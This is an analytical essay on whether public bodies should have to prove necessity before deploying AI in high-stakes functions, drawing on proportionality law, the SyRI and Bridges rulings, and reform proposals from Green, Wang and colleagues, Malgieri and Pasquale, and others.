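# Formal necessity tests before deploying AI in high-stakes public functions

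## What a necessity test asks

A necessity test formally requires a public body to show, before it uses an AI system, that it needs the system for a stated purpose and that a less harmful alternative would not do. Public bodies use such systems to choose which benefit claims to check, match faces in a street against a police watchlist, and sort visa applications. The test comes from human rights law, which requires governments to justify measures that intrude on people's lives, and some governments have since written versions of it into their rules for AI. A test of fitness for purpose is narrower, requiring only evidence that a system performs its stated task well enough in the setting where staff will use it.

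The deployer is the body that uses a system in its work, and the provider is the company or office that builds or sells it. The deployer is mainly responsible for a necessity test, since it knows what problem it wants to solve and what else it could do about it.

### Why the question comes before use

People can't switch to a different benefits office or border force the way they can switch online stores, and a formal right to refuse may be worth little. In 2015 a Nigerian man applied for asylum in Hungary, saying he feared persecution at home because he was gay. The authorities rejected his application after a psychologist's report did not confirm his sexual orientation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on such reports in 2018. According to its press release *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018), consent to the tests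 is not necessarily free even where it is formally required, because a refusal is likely to count against the applicant.

A model can also do harm faster than a caseworker, because it applies its mistakes to everyone it scores rather than to one caseload. From the early 2010s, the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithmic system to estimate the risk of fraud among parents receiving childcare benefits. Under the harsh law of the time, a suspicion of fraud or an innocent error could lead the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received. Thousands of families fell into debt. Investigators established only years later that the system broke privacy law and relied on discriminatory risk indicators, and the government resigned in 2021. Parents had a right of appeal in principle throughout, but each appeal corrects only one case, and only people who realise something has gone wrong will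 appeal.

Public bodies are also in a different legal position from companies. Much of human rights, criminal procedure and administrative law exists to protect people against a powerful state, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the duties it imposes still apply when the state uses AI. It also suggests a sunset clause for systems that make decisions about people, so that permission to use them lapses after a set time. This would complement a test before use, because the agency would have to justify using the system again once it had real results.

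### The four questions

The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, treats some rights as absolute, such as the ban on torture. Others it qualifies, including respect for private life, which most government AI touches. A state may interfere with a qualified right only where the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society". Proportionality is the legal requirement that a measure's benefit justify its interference with people's rights, and judges use it to decide whether that phrase applies. Lord Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, sets out the test that British courts use. Reed is president of the UK Supreme Court. The test has four parts:

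1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. **Suitability.** Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
3. **Necessity.** Could the state have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising" the objective?
4. **Balance.** Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the importance of the objective, counting the objective only so far as the measure will actually advance it?

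Legality comes first. If the measure has no proper basis in law, a court never reaches the list.

Reed traces the idea to German administrative law and the four-part form to a Canadian Supreme Court judgment of 1986. The European Court of Human Rights takes a less structured approach to the same issues. EU law uses three steps (appropriateness, necessity, and proportionality in a narrow sense). Under the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)'s *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019), a measure that fails the necessity step is not assessed further. British judges are less strict about the order. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a sanctions case, the UK Supreme Court quoted an earlier judgment that calls the four requirements "logically separate" but accepts that they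 overlap in practice.

The outcome of a necessity test can depend on its exact wording. In Reed's version, the alternative must not "unacceptably" compromise the objective, so an option that works slightly less well can still defeat the measure. *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (Public Law for Everyone, 2025) reports that the majority spoke of a less intrusive measure that achieves the aim "without compromising" it. Read literally, that lets an agency reject any alternative that performs even a little worse. AI systems usually offer a modest gain over existing practice, so whether the test includes "unacceptably" can determine whether they pass.

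The first three questions consider the measure in relation to its purpose. Only the fourth, balance, takes full account of how badly the measure hurts people. Reed credits this point to Beverley McLachlin, a former Canadian chief justice.

Judges give weight to the public authority's view rather than deciding afresh, especially in fields such as national security and economic policy. The Strasbourg court allows states more room where it can see that national authorities considered proportionality carefully, so an agency that examined the alternatives beforehand is in a better position if someone sues. A Dutch court applied a necessity test to SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court gave the state a special responsibility to strike the right balance when it applies new technology.

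### Where fitness for purpose belongs

Fitness for purpose bears on suitability, because a system that cannot do its task has no rational connection to the aim, and the inquiry can stop there. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that accuracy on a test set does not establish that a system can do its task. They also want evidence that the output measures what the agency takes it to measure, that the data support the relationship the agency asserts, and that both hold for the people and place where the system will run. For example, arrest records reflect surveillance and recording practices as well as offending, so predicting arrests well does not show that a model can identify who is dangerous. Mukundan and colleagues would count a claimed benefit in the proportionality assessment only so far as evidence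 supports the inference behind it, so weak evidence of fitness also weakens the agency's case at the balancing stage.

Strong evidence that a tool is fit for its purpose, however, does not show that it is necessary. The Hungarian asylum case illustrates the difference, though imperfectly, because reliability was also at issue. Several governments and the European Commission disputed the reliability of the psychologist's methods, and the Court of Justice of the European Union thought it limited at best. But the Court also gave a second reason, which would still apply if the test were better. The report was not essential, because the authorities must employ staff with the right skills, and those staff can judge whether an applicant's statements are consistent and plausible.

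From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9. The scores drew on more than 40 features, including race, gender and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. It argues that in a state as unequal as Wisconsin, dropout is so closely tied to the school and its surroundings that individual scores may add little. The 2025 conference version stresses that this holds even if the individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data about whole schools or districts predicts dropout just as reliably and shows more clearly what the state should do.

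*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. Nobody can therefore tell from the department's own records what the scores achieved.

### An invented benefits office

This example and its numbers are invented. A benefits office can make 1,000 checks a year. When caseworkers choose the claims to check, they find 200 errors. When a model chooses the claims, 1,000 checks turn up 240 errors. A simpler application form, which the office has not tried, would prevent 300 errors.

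The model is fit for purpose. It finds 24 errors per hundred checks where the caseworkers find 20, and it leads to checks on slightly fewer people whose claims were correct (760 instead of 800). If the office's aim is to reduce wrong payments, the model also passes on suitability. It fails on necessity because the form reduces them more, without scoring anybody.

The office could use both the form and the model. The question would then be how much the model adds once the form is in place. The figure of 240 doesn't measure that, because it comes from claims that included the mistakes the form now prevents. The office would have to test the model again on claims without those mistakes.

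The office can also change the test's result by rewording its aim. If the aim is to catch deliberate fraud, a clearer form no longer counts as an alternative, because it mostly prevents honest mistakes, and the case for the model looks much stronger. If the aim is to modernise checking with data analysis, only the model can meet it, and the test is worthless. This is why the EDPS wants objectives to be specific and measurable, and wants lawmakers to describe the problem before the solution.

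Without the form, the case is harder to decide. The caseworkers' own choices are still an alternative, arguably a less intrusive one, but they find 40 fewer errors. Deciding whether losing those 40 compromises the aim "unacceptably" takes judgment as well as arithmetic. The office could also hire more caseworkers. At their current rate, 200 extra checks would find another 40 errors and match the model, provided the rate held as they worked further down the pile.

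Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied a version of that last choice. Their imagined agency wants to reach the worst-off part of a population and can screen only some people. It can improve its predictor or screen more people, and the authors compare the two with a "prediction-access ratio":

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{marginal value of expanding access}}{\text{marginal value of better prediction}}$$

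A ratio above 1 means that a small increase in screening capacity helps more than an equally small improvement in prediction. In the mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 whenever the predictor explains 20 to 50% of the variation in outcomes, the target group makes up at least 15% of the population, and the agency screens no more than half the population. Most current systems reportedly explain about 20%. Better prediction helps more mainly when a predictor explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern. The agency should expand screening if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below the ratio.

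I would not carry that result straight over to fraud checks. 

The ratio is based on the assumption that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is reasonable for job support, but a fraud check can take an innocent claimant's time and money and make them lose sleep. The ratio leaves out this harm from extra checks.

Researchers in New York City redesigned the summons for low-level offences so that the court date and the consequence of missing it stood out, and added text message reminders. Missed court dates fell by 13 to 21%, and courts issued 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years, according to *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020). The study did not compare the form with a predictive model, so it cannot show that a form would work better, but it does show why an agency should price a simple option before buying a more complex one.

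### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof loses, and a real necessity test puts that burden on the agency. The EDPS tells EU lawmakers that they must first assess how well existing measures work, and that a measure "not proven to be necessary should not be proposed" until they have changed it. Mukundan and colleagues also place the burden on the agency in the case of AI, but for a different reason. Otherwise, a person whom a model has labelled would have to disprove a hidden trait, often with no way to do so.

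ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, has turned the principle into a procedure in its draft *Necessity Assessment*. Under the draft, an organisation does the assessment before development or procurement begins and records every alternative it rejected, with evidence. Convenience or low cost alone cannot justify a more complex system, and one possible result is that the organisation should not propose the system at all. The draft is a voluntary standard, and its rule on cost seems stricter than the courts' wording, under which an agency can argue that a very expensive alternative would compromise its aim.

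### Four kinds of gate

A gate is any step that a system must pass before an agency may use it. Gates differ in who must persuade whom and in whether "do not deploy" is a possible result.

A **published questionnaire** requires the deployer to answer set questions about a system's purpose, data and likely effects, and to post the answers. Canada's federal government uses one. The deployer need not convince anybody, so in practice the burden of challenging poor answers falls on outsiders. The result is usually a risk rating with matching safeguards. "Do not deploy" is not a possible result, though an agency may drop a plan that it would be embarrassed to publish. The EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies must carry out before they use a high-risk system, is somewhat similar. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes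 a duty to assess the effects and plan how to reduce them.

A **binding condition** allows use only if the deployer meets stated requirements, such as testing before launch. Missing evidence counts against the deployer, which may not use the system if it falls short. The weakness is that the deploying agency often judges its own compliance, and its officials may have power to grant a waiver (a written decision that excuses a system from a requirement). The effect also depends on what the condition requires. The invented model would meet a requirement to outperform current practice, because 240 is more than 200.

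Under a **ban with exceptions**, the default is not to deploy, and the deployer must show that its use fits an exception. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues connect the ban to doubts stated in the Act about the science of emotion inference, so lawmakers settled part of the fitness question for everyone. An agency can still read an exception generously, and unless someone outside the agency has to agree first, any dispute over that reading starts only after the system is running.

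**Approval by an outside body** leaves the decision to a court, a regulator or an elected council. The deployer must prove necessity to a body that has no stake in the project and can refuse. The EU AI Act requires such authorisation for some uses of AI in criminal investigations. But an outside body mostly sees the deployer's file, and it may have neither the staff nor the legal duty to look for alternatives the file leaves out. If nobody at the benefits office had thought of the simpler form, a council reading its application would probably have missed it too.

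## Proposals to make agencies prove the need first

Governments worried about an algorithm in a high-stakes decision often keep it and require a person to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that take this approach, and concluded that it mostly doesn't work. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more. When they do overrule the algorithm, they tend to make the decision worse. Human oversight also gives agency leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

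In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges at sentencing consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it may not change any.

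### Green's two stages

Green wants the agency to write a report justifying its use of the algorithm, in place of human oversight. Legislators would rule out some uses. For the rest, the report would cover how much individual judgment the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is at that task. A trustworthy algorithm may largely take over a decision that follows fixed rules, and an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs judgment. In all other cases, people would keep making the decision without the algorithm unless experiments show that it improves their decisions. Green wants those experiments done before launch, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the system. In 2022 Green knew of no policy that required them.

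The agency would then publish the report, and could not start until the public or an elected body approved it. Green offers two models for this. Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. US federal agencies must publish draft regulations, take comments and explain how they dealt with them. These models differ more than Green acknowledges. The council can reject a proposal, whereas a federal agency makes the final decision itself after responding to comments, and the courts may review it afterwards.

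Most of the report would concern whether the algorithm is fit for its purpose. Green raises the possibility of a less harmful alternative mainly in a footnote, which adds that agencies and the public should ask whether a particular algorithm is a desirable kind of reform. The hypothetical benefits office could meet the requirements on judgment, trustworthiness and experiments without ever considering a simpler form.

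### Predictions about individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers bail scores and school dropout scores, but not software that applies hand-written eligibility rules or a model that picks which streets police should patrol. A model that looks for errors in existing benefit claims is a borderline case because the error has already happened, although Wang and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example.

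They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems, and checked each one for seven flaws:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a court sets higher bail because a score predicts reoffending, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
2. The model predicts a stand-in for what the agency cares about. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicts healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs. Unequal access to care makes costs a poor guide to needs.
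3. The training data come from somewhere else. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS has 137 inputs, and a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well.
5. Error rates differ between groups, and better engineering cannot remove the difference.
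6. A real way to challenge decisions costs money and staff time, which eats into the savings. None of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate one.
7. People adapt. One proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, and so given patients less reason to look after them.

The trouble with error rates is arithmetic. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 200 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 400 of 1,000 in another. A score catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do go on to reoffend. That looks even-handed. But in the first group it wrongly flags 80 of the 800 people who would not have reoffended, or 10%, and in the second it wrongly flags 160 of 600, or 27%. In general:

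$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot c$$

Here *p* is the share of the group that will reoffend, *v* is the share of flags that are correct and *c* is the share of reoffenders the score flags. If *p* differs between two groups but *v* and *c* are the same, the false positive rate must also differ, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven. All seven entries for Velogica, a life insurance score, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research. They also chose the eight systems for being consequential, so the pattern may be weaker in a system picked at random. Their examples predate today's models. A stronger model could make better predictions, but one trained on healthcare costs would still predict costs.

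Wang and colleagues want the developer or the agency to answer 27 questions about these flaws before deployment, and to drop the project if it can't. Their 2023 draft called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, they argue instead that predictive optimization fails on its own terms, which is a claim more about performance than about the burden of proof. In the draft, they also accept that a system may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would avoid the flaws without doing other serious harm. Their alternatives include a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and plain published categories like those US authorities used to ration the first Covid vaccines.

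### Who gives permission

Wang and colleagues do not assign anyone to judge the answers. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) would give that job to a licensing authority. High-risk AI would be unlawful until the applicant showed that it met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They build on EU data protection law, which already requires organisations to prove that they handle personal data lawfully. They would add prior approval, and they suggest periodic audits and renewals.

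A licence would cover only certain purposes. Researchers who studied users of the Bing search engine found that tiny tremors in how people move a mouse may point to Parkinson's disease. Under the scheme, a healthcare provider could get a licence to use that inference for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to use it to discriminate could not. Malgieri and Pasquale would also consider licensing face recognition to check people against a specialised database of terrorists, but not to find benefits fraud, which they compare to killing a fly with a sledgehammer. Their objection is about proportionality, so it would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

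The scheme fits public bodies less well. The burden falls mainly on the company that provides the system, which can't know whether a particular benefits office needs it. Malgieri and Pasquale also accept that older systems might keep running without a licence, which would exempt much of what governments already use.

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* would require agencies to justify using high-risk systems. The institute is an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for law reform, and its council approved the draft rules in January 2022. An agency would first assess the system's benefits and risks. An outside panel of experts would then examine the source code and data and test the system. The public would comment on the agency's and the panel's reports, and the agency would decide whether an algorithm serves its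 purpose better than a more human process. A supervisory authority could send a faulty decision back for reconsideration but could not overturn it. The agency would repeat the process after six months and then every two years.

*AI and the Public Sector*, a paper by Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) for the UK campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes a regulator that would be independent of government and industry, answer to Parliament and have the power to prevent deployment. The regulator could also run "use-case authorisation", which limits a system to the tasks and settings that the agency disclosed. If the invented office had permission to use its model on benefit claims, it would need new permission before it scored housing applicants. Permission for high-risk systems would expire under a sunset clause unless the regulator renewed it.

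Like Green, Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts tasks by whether they suit AI, but the two disagree about routine tasks where a mistake could violate someone's rights. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, although the standard for "trustworthy" rises with the stakes. Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks routine tasks that affect rights may be the hardest cases, because reviewers stop checking for mistakes once a system has been right for long enough. If Green's own evidence about human oversight is sound, that worry is hard to dismiss, since even a very reliable system makes some mistakes.

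### Comparing AI with the alternatives

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, has published a practical guide to the comparison that a necessity test needs. In *To AI or Not to AI*, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) tell agencies to start with a problem, measure how bad it is now and set a target before listing possible solutions, including some without AI. For benefits fraud, they suggest simple rules that flag odd claims, better software for human reviewers, two-factor authentication, and prevention and education in place of detection after the fact.

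Any AI option on the list then goes through the "AI Fit Assessment", which has four criteria:

- Evidence base: does research show that this kind of system works for this use, and works better than the alternatives?
- Data quality: are the data accurate and representative, and may the agency lawfully and ethically use them for this purpose?
- Organisational readiness: does the agency have the staff, infrastructure and support to run and monitor the system?
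- Risk assessments: what did they find, and how will the agency reduce the risks?

A vendor's refusal to answer counts as a red flag, even if the vendor cites trade secrets. Meeting the four criteria only makes AI a viable option, which the agency still has to compare with the alternatives. The agency should repeat the evaluation during development and after launch, regardless of how much it has already spent.

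The guide is voluntary, and agencies make all the decisions themselves. Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to publish their reasoning at least when they go ahead with AI, but treat publishing rejections as optional. That is unfortunate, because outsiders who see only the approvals can't tell whether an agency ever rejects a proposed use.

### "AI first"

Governments have also been pushing their agencies in the opposite direction, toward using more AI. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 has an "AI first" policy, under which companies and public bodies should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, while weighing its benefits and risks. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, as UK prime minister, told the civil service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same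 standard. The UK's AI plan for the justice system aims to give every member of staff an AI assistant. In the US, Srinivasan and Laird counted 13 states, plus the District of Columbia, with executive orders on AI. Most of these orders tell agencies to look for new ways to use it.

Both the European and the British wording make using AI the default policy, so an official who would rather not use it has to explain why the task is an exception, though neither wording requires the official to file reasons.

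The two approaches are compatible in principle. Virginia lets state agencies use AI only if they have determined that it is the best of several options, and nothing stops an agency from considering AI first and then rejecting it. The approaches conflict when there is little evidence. The invented benefits office has a working model and an untried idea for a form. Under a necessity test, the office has to investigate the form before it uses the model. Under "AI first", the office starts with the model, and somebody has to argue for the form.

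### Untested humans

Defenders of AI adoption can fairly reply that human decision-makers also make mistakes, and that nobody makes them pass a test before they start. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, describing human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and accepting that agencies rarely check whether their rules achieve anything. The arithmetic of unequal error rates also applies to judges, but nobody has tabulated their errors. Requiring proof only for the new system therefore protects the agency's existing practice, whether good or bad.

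Green answers that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo, because agencies can reform in other ways. But canceling a purchase doesn't guarantee that another reform will follow. Srinivasan and Laird's answer is better: measure current practice first. If caseworkers perform worse than assumed, that rightly strengthens the case for the model. The comparison should also include simple scoring formulas that staff can calculate by hand, which Wang and colleagues report can match machine learning on a range of tasks.

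Even a model that beats people at prediction may not make better decisions. Wang and colleagues re-examine a proposal to use predictions of death to decide which US Medicare patients get hip and knee replacements. Moving surgery away from the riskiest tenth of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The prediction would be wrong for nearly four in five of the patients who had to wait. The model also doesn't estimate who would benefit most from the operation, which a surgeon would want to know.

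### The cost of waiting

People go without a system's benefits while it is being assessed. If the hypothetical model does find 40 more errors a year, a year of assessment leaves those 40 undetected, and some may be underpayments to people who need the money. The loss is much worse for a tool that detects a disease early. The harm from delay is the best argument for "AI first", and none of these proposals estimates its size. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that someone still has to estimate what a licensing scheme would cost to run.

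Deploying AI too quickly can also harm people. At the height of the pandemic, California's employment department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. According to Srinivasan and Laird, it led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of which were legitimate. Stopping a system late can also hurt people who have come to rely on it. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose users were distressed when Italy's data protection authority acted against it in 2023. And delaying a system deprives the public of something only if the system's benefit is real. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that the UK's Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that Microsoft's Copilot assistant improved productivity, though that was a single evaluation of a product that keeps changing.

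Most of the proposals limit the delay by covering only high-stakes systems. Wang and colleagues would also demand more from a system that imposes burdens, such as detention, than from one that provides opportunities. That seems right, and it suggests that an agency could start with less evidence where mistakes are easy to reverse, if its permission expired soon and renewal depended on results. Since models now change within months, a long assessment may describe a system that the vendor has already replaced.

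### Writing the criteria

A standard general enough to cover tax, policing and hospitals gives little guidance on any of them. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that the grounds for refusing a licence still need work. Green requires evidence that an algorithm "improves" decisions but lets the word's meaning depend on context. Canada's federal government has had similar doubts about general criteria.

Courts manage with a general test. British judges apply the same four questions to very different measures, and the parties supply the detail. A rule for agencies can fix in advance the list of questions, which side has to answer them and what happens if it can't, but each agency has to set its own thresholds. Srinivasan and Laird advise agencies to write their own scoring rubric and "no-go criteria." An agency can write easy ones, so someone else should see them before the results come in. Green's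 outright bans avoid this problem for a few uses, because the legislature has already ruled those uses out.

### Justifications written to order

An agency that has already decided to use an AI system can write its report to justify the decision, by rewording its aim or leaving out a better alternative. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants agencies to publish their assessments to prevent box-ticking, but publication helps only if someone reads them and knows what is missing.

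The European Law Institute's expert panel would be a stronger check on reports that overstate a system's accuracy, because experts who can run the system themselves will notice the error. They are less likely to notice a simpler form that nobody proposed. Srinivasan and Laird's order of work helps more with that, since an agency that records its problem, baseline and target before it talks to vendors will find it harder to reword the aim later. This works only if outsiders can check the date of the record.

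Outsiders sometimes find the flaw without any report from the agency. Oregon dropped a tool for screening families for child welfare investigations after critics reported racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A sunset clause would give outsiders a regular chance to check. When the hypothetical office applied for renewal, they could compare its forecast of 240 errors with the number the model had actually found.

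## Two court rulings on need: SyRI and Bridges

In 2020 a Dutch court and an English court applied the proportionality test to systems that public bodies were already using. The Dutch case was about SyRI, which searched linked government records for signs of welfare fraud. The English case was about police cameras that matched the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. Both public bodies lost, but neither court found that a less intrusive method would have achieved the same aim.

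### What SyRI did

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication. Dutch agencies had been linking records to find fraud for about a decade before a 2014 law gave SyRI its own legal basis. In one early project, officials checked the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against their water use. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the English text of its ruling, the Hague District Court described how SyRI worked under the new law:

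1. A group of agencies asked the minister of social affairs to run a joint project. Municipalities, the tax authorities, the benefits agencies and the immigration service could all take part.
2. The agencies sent their records to an intermediary, which replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for unlikelier ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off.
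3. The intermediary decoded the flagged records and passed them to government analysts, who picked the people worth investigating.
4. The minister sent the agencies a risk report on each of those people, and could keep it on a register for two years.

The agencies could draw on 17 categories of data, including taxes, debts, fines, property, pensions, education and housing. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list. The ministry announced each project in the official gazette, but it did not have to tell people that it had used their data or that a risk report about them existed.

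Agencies launched five projects under the law, most of them in parts of Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The ruling contains no figure for the fraud the projects uncovered. The claimants, a coalition of civil liberties groups supported by a trade union confederation, argued that the projects had been fruitless.

### The steps SyRI passed

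The court left open whether the SyRI law was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because the law failed on other grounds. Everyone agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, so the dispute was about need. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. The judges decided that losses on this scale justified legislating for a tool like SyRI, and that human rights case law did not require the state to show beforehand that the tool worked.

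This is the weakest part of the ruling. The size of a problem doesn't show that a particular tool reduces it. A state can fairly object that it cannot prove a new tool effective before anyone has used it, but Dutch agencies had already used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014. Under the 2014 law, they also had to report back to the minister on what came of the risk reports, so by 2020 the ministry should have known what SyRI had found.

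The claimants also proposed demanding more proof from people when they apply for benefits, as an alternative to SyRI. The judges answered that the claimants had not supplied enough facts to show that better checks at that stage would make SyRI unnecessary. This puts the burden of proof on the challenger, the opposite of what the EDPS tells EU lawmakers. If the invented benefits office went to court on these terms, its critics would have to show, without the office's records, that the simpler form works.

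### Secrecy and the fair balance

SyRI failed at the last step, the fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion into private life, mainly because of secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model, its warning signs or the data any project had used, because people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, and that inspectors had validated the model, but the judges could not check either statement.

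The judges also couldn't see how anyone could contest a risk report without knowing what had produced it. They couldn't tell either whether the model flagged people for being poor or having an immigrant background, which was a real risk given the mass of data and the choice of districts. The state pointed out that human analysts reviewed every flag, but this didn't help because the analysts' method was also secret.

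The court accepted that other legal safeguards might make up for the model's secrecy, but found those safeguards missing. On paper, the SyRI rules contained something close to a full necessity test. Each agency had to show that its data were necessary for the project, that the harm to people was not disproportionate, and that no less invasive method would reasonably serve. But each agency judged only its own data, and nobody independent reviewed the combination beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore the advice. The state had carried out one DPIA, for the law as a whole, before the EU's current data protection rules applied. It could not explain why it had not done one for each of the five projects.

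The judges declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. They left in place agencies' general power to share data to fight fraud, and held that risk profiling does not in itself breach the Convention. They also declined to order the state to release its risk models, saying a separate procedure was available for that, so the case ended without anyone outside government learning whether the model discriminated.

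### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used a facial recognition system called AFR Locate at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. For each event, officers compiled a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. When people passed a camera, software measured their faces and scored how similar they were to each face on the watchlist. A score above a threshold triggered an alert. An officer then compared the two pictures and, if they seemed to match, colleagues nearby could approach the person. The software deleted the facial measurements of people who triggered no alert almost at once, but the police kept the ordinary video for 31 days.

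The system could scan 50 faces a second, and may have scanned around 500,000 in 2017 and 2018. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal cited one officer's count of 290 alerts over about a year, of which 82 were correct and 208, or 72%, were false.

That share of false alerts is high partly because few wanted people walk past a camera. The force's limit was one false alert per 1,000 people scanned. In an invented example, 10,000 people pass, five are on the watchlist, and the software spots four of those five. At the force's limit, it also raises about ten false alerts, so about 71% of its alerts are wrong even though it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the crowd. Lowering the match threshold would catch more wanted people but also flag more innocent ones.

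Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged the system with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He had come within range of the cameras twice. On 21 December 2017, on a busy shopping street, the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018, outside a defence exhibition, it produced one match, which was correct. The woman it identified had a conviction for a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and the police took no further action.

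### The five grounds of appeal

A lower court ruled for the police in 2019. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in August 2020, accepting three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal.

The first was legality. The judges accepted that the police could use the cameras and that a force's published policies can count as law, but found that these policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. One document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. On location, the force had written only that it deployed the system at all types of event, without setting any condition, for example that there be reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist would be there.

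Once the judges had found that the legality requirement was not met, they did not need to consider proportionality, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. Bridges's lawyers did not dispute the first two steps of the proportionality test and made no submissions on the third, whether the police could have used something less intrusive, so the Court of Appeal never examined it. The lawyers argued instead about the balance, and wanted the court to weigh the intrusion on everyone the cameras had scanned, not only on Bridges.

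The judges refused to add up the effects on everyone scanned. Bridges had complained only about the system's use on him, on two occasions. The judges also thought the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not become weighty because other people shared it. They wrote that balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication".

I'm not sure that is fair to the passers-by.

The lower court had counted the benefits to the whole community, including the two arrests. If courts add up benefits across people but not intrusions, scanning a large crowd will nearly always look more proportionate than scanning a small one. The appeal judges accepted that a court might count the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general policy or a statute.

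The DPIA failed because the legal framework was inadequate. The force had assessed legality, necessity and proportionality and concluded that it satisfied all three. It was wrong about legality, so its DPIA did not address the risks created by officers' wide discretion. The judges thought some of the broader criticism of the DPIA was unjustified, because it had stated plainly that the force meant to process as many people as possible.

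The equality duty requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never established whether the software was biased. He did not claim that it was, and the court had no evidence of bias. The manufacturer would not release the details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force, because it could not delegate the duty.

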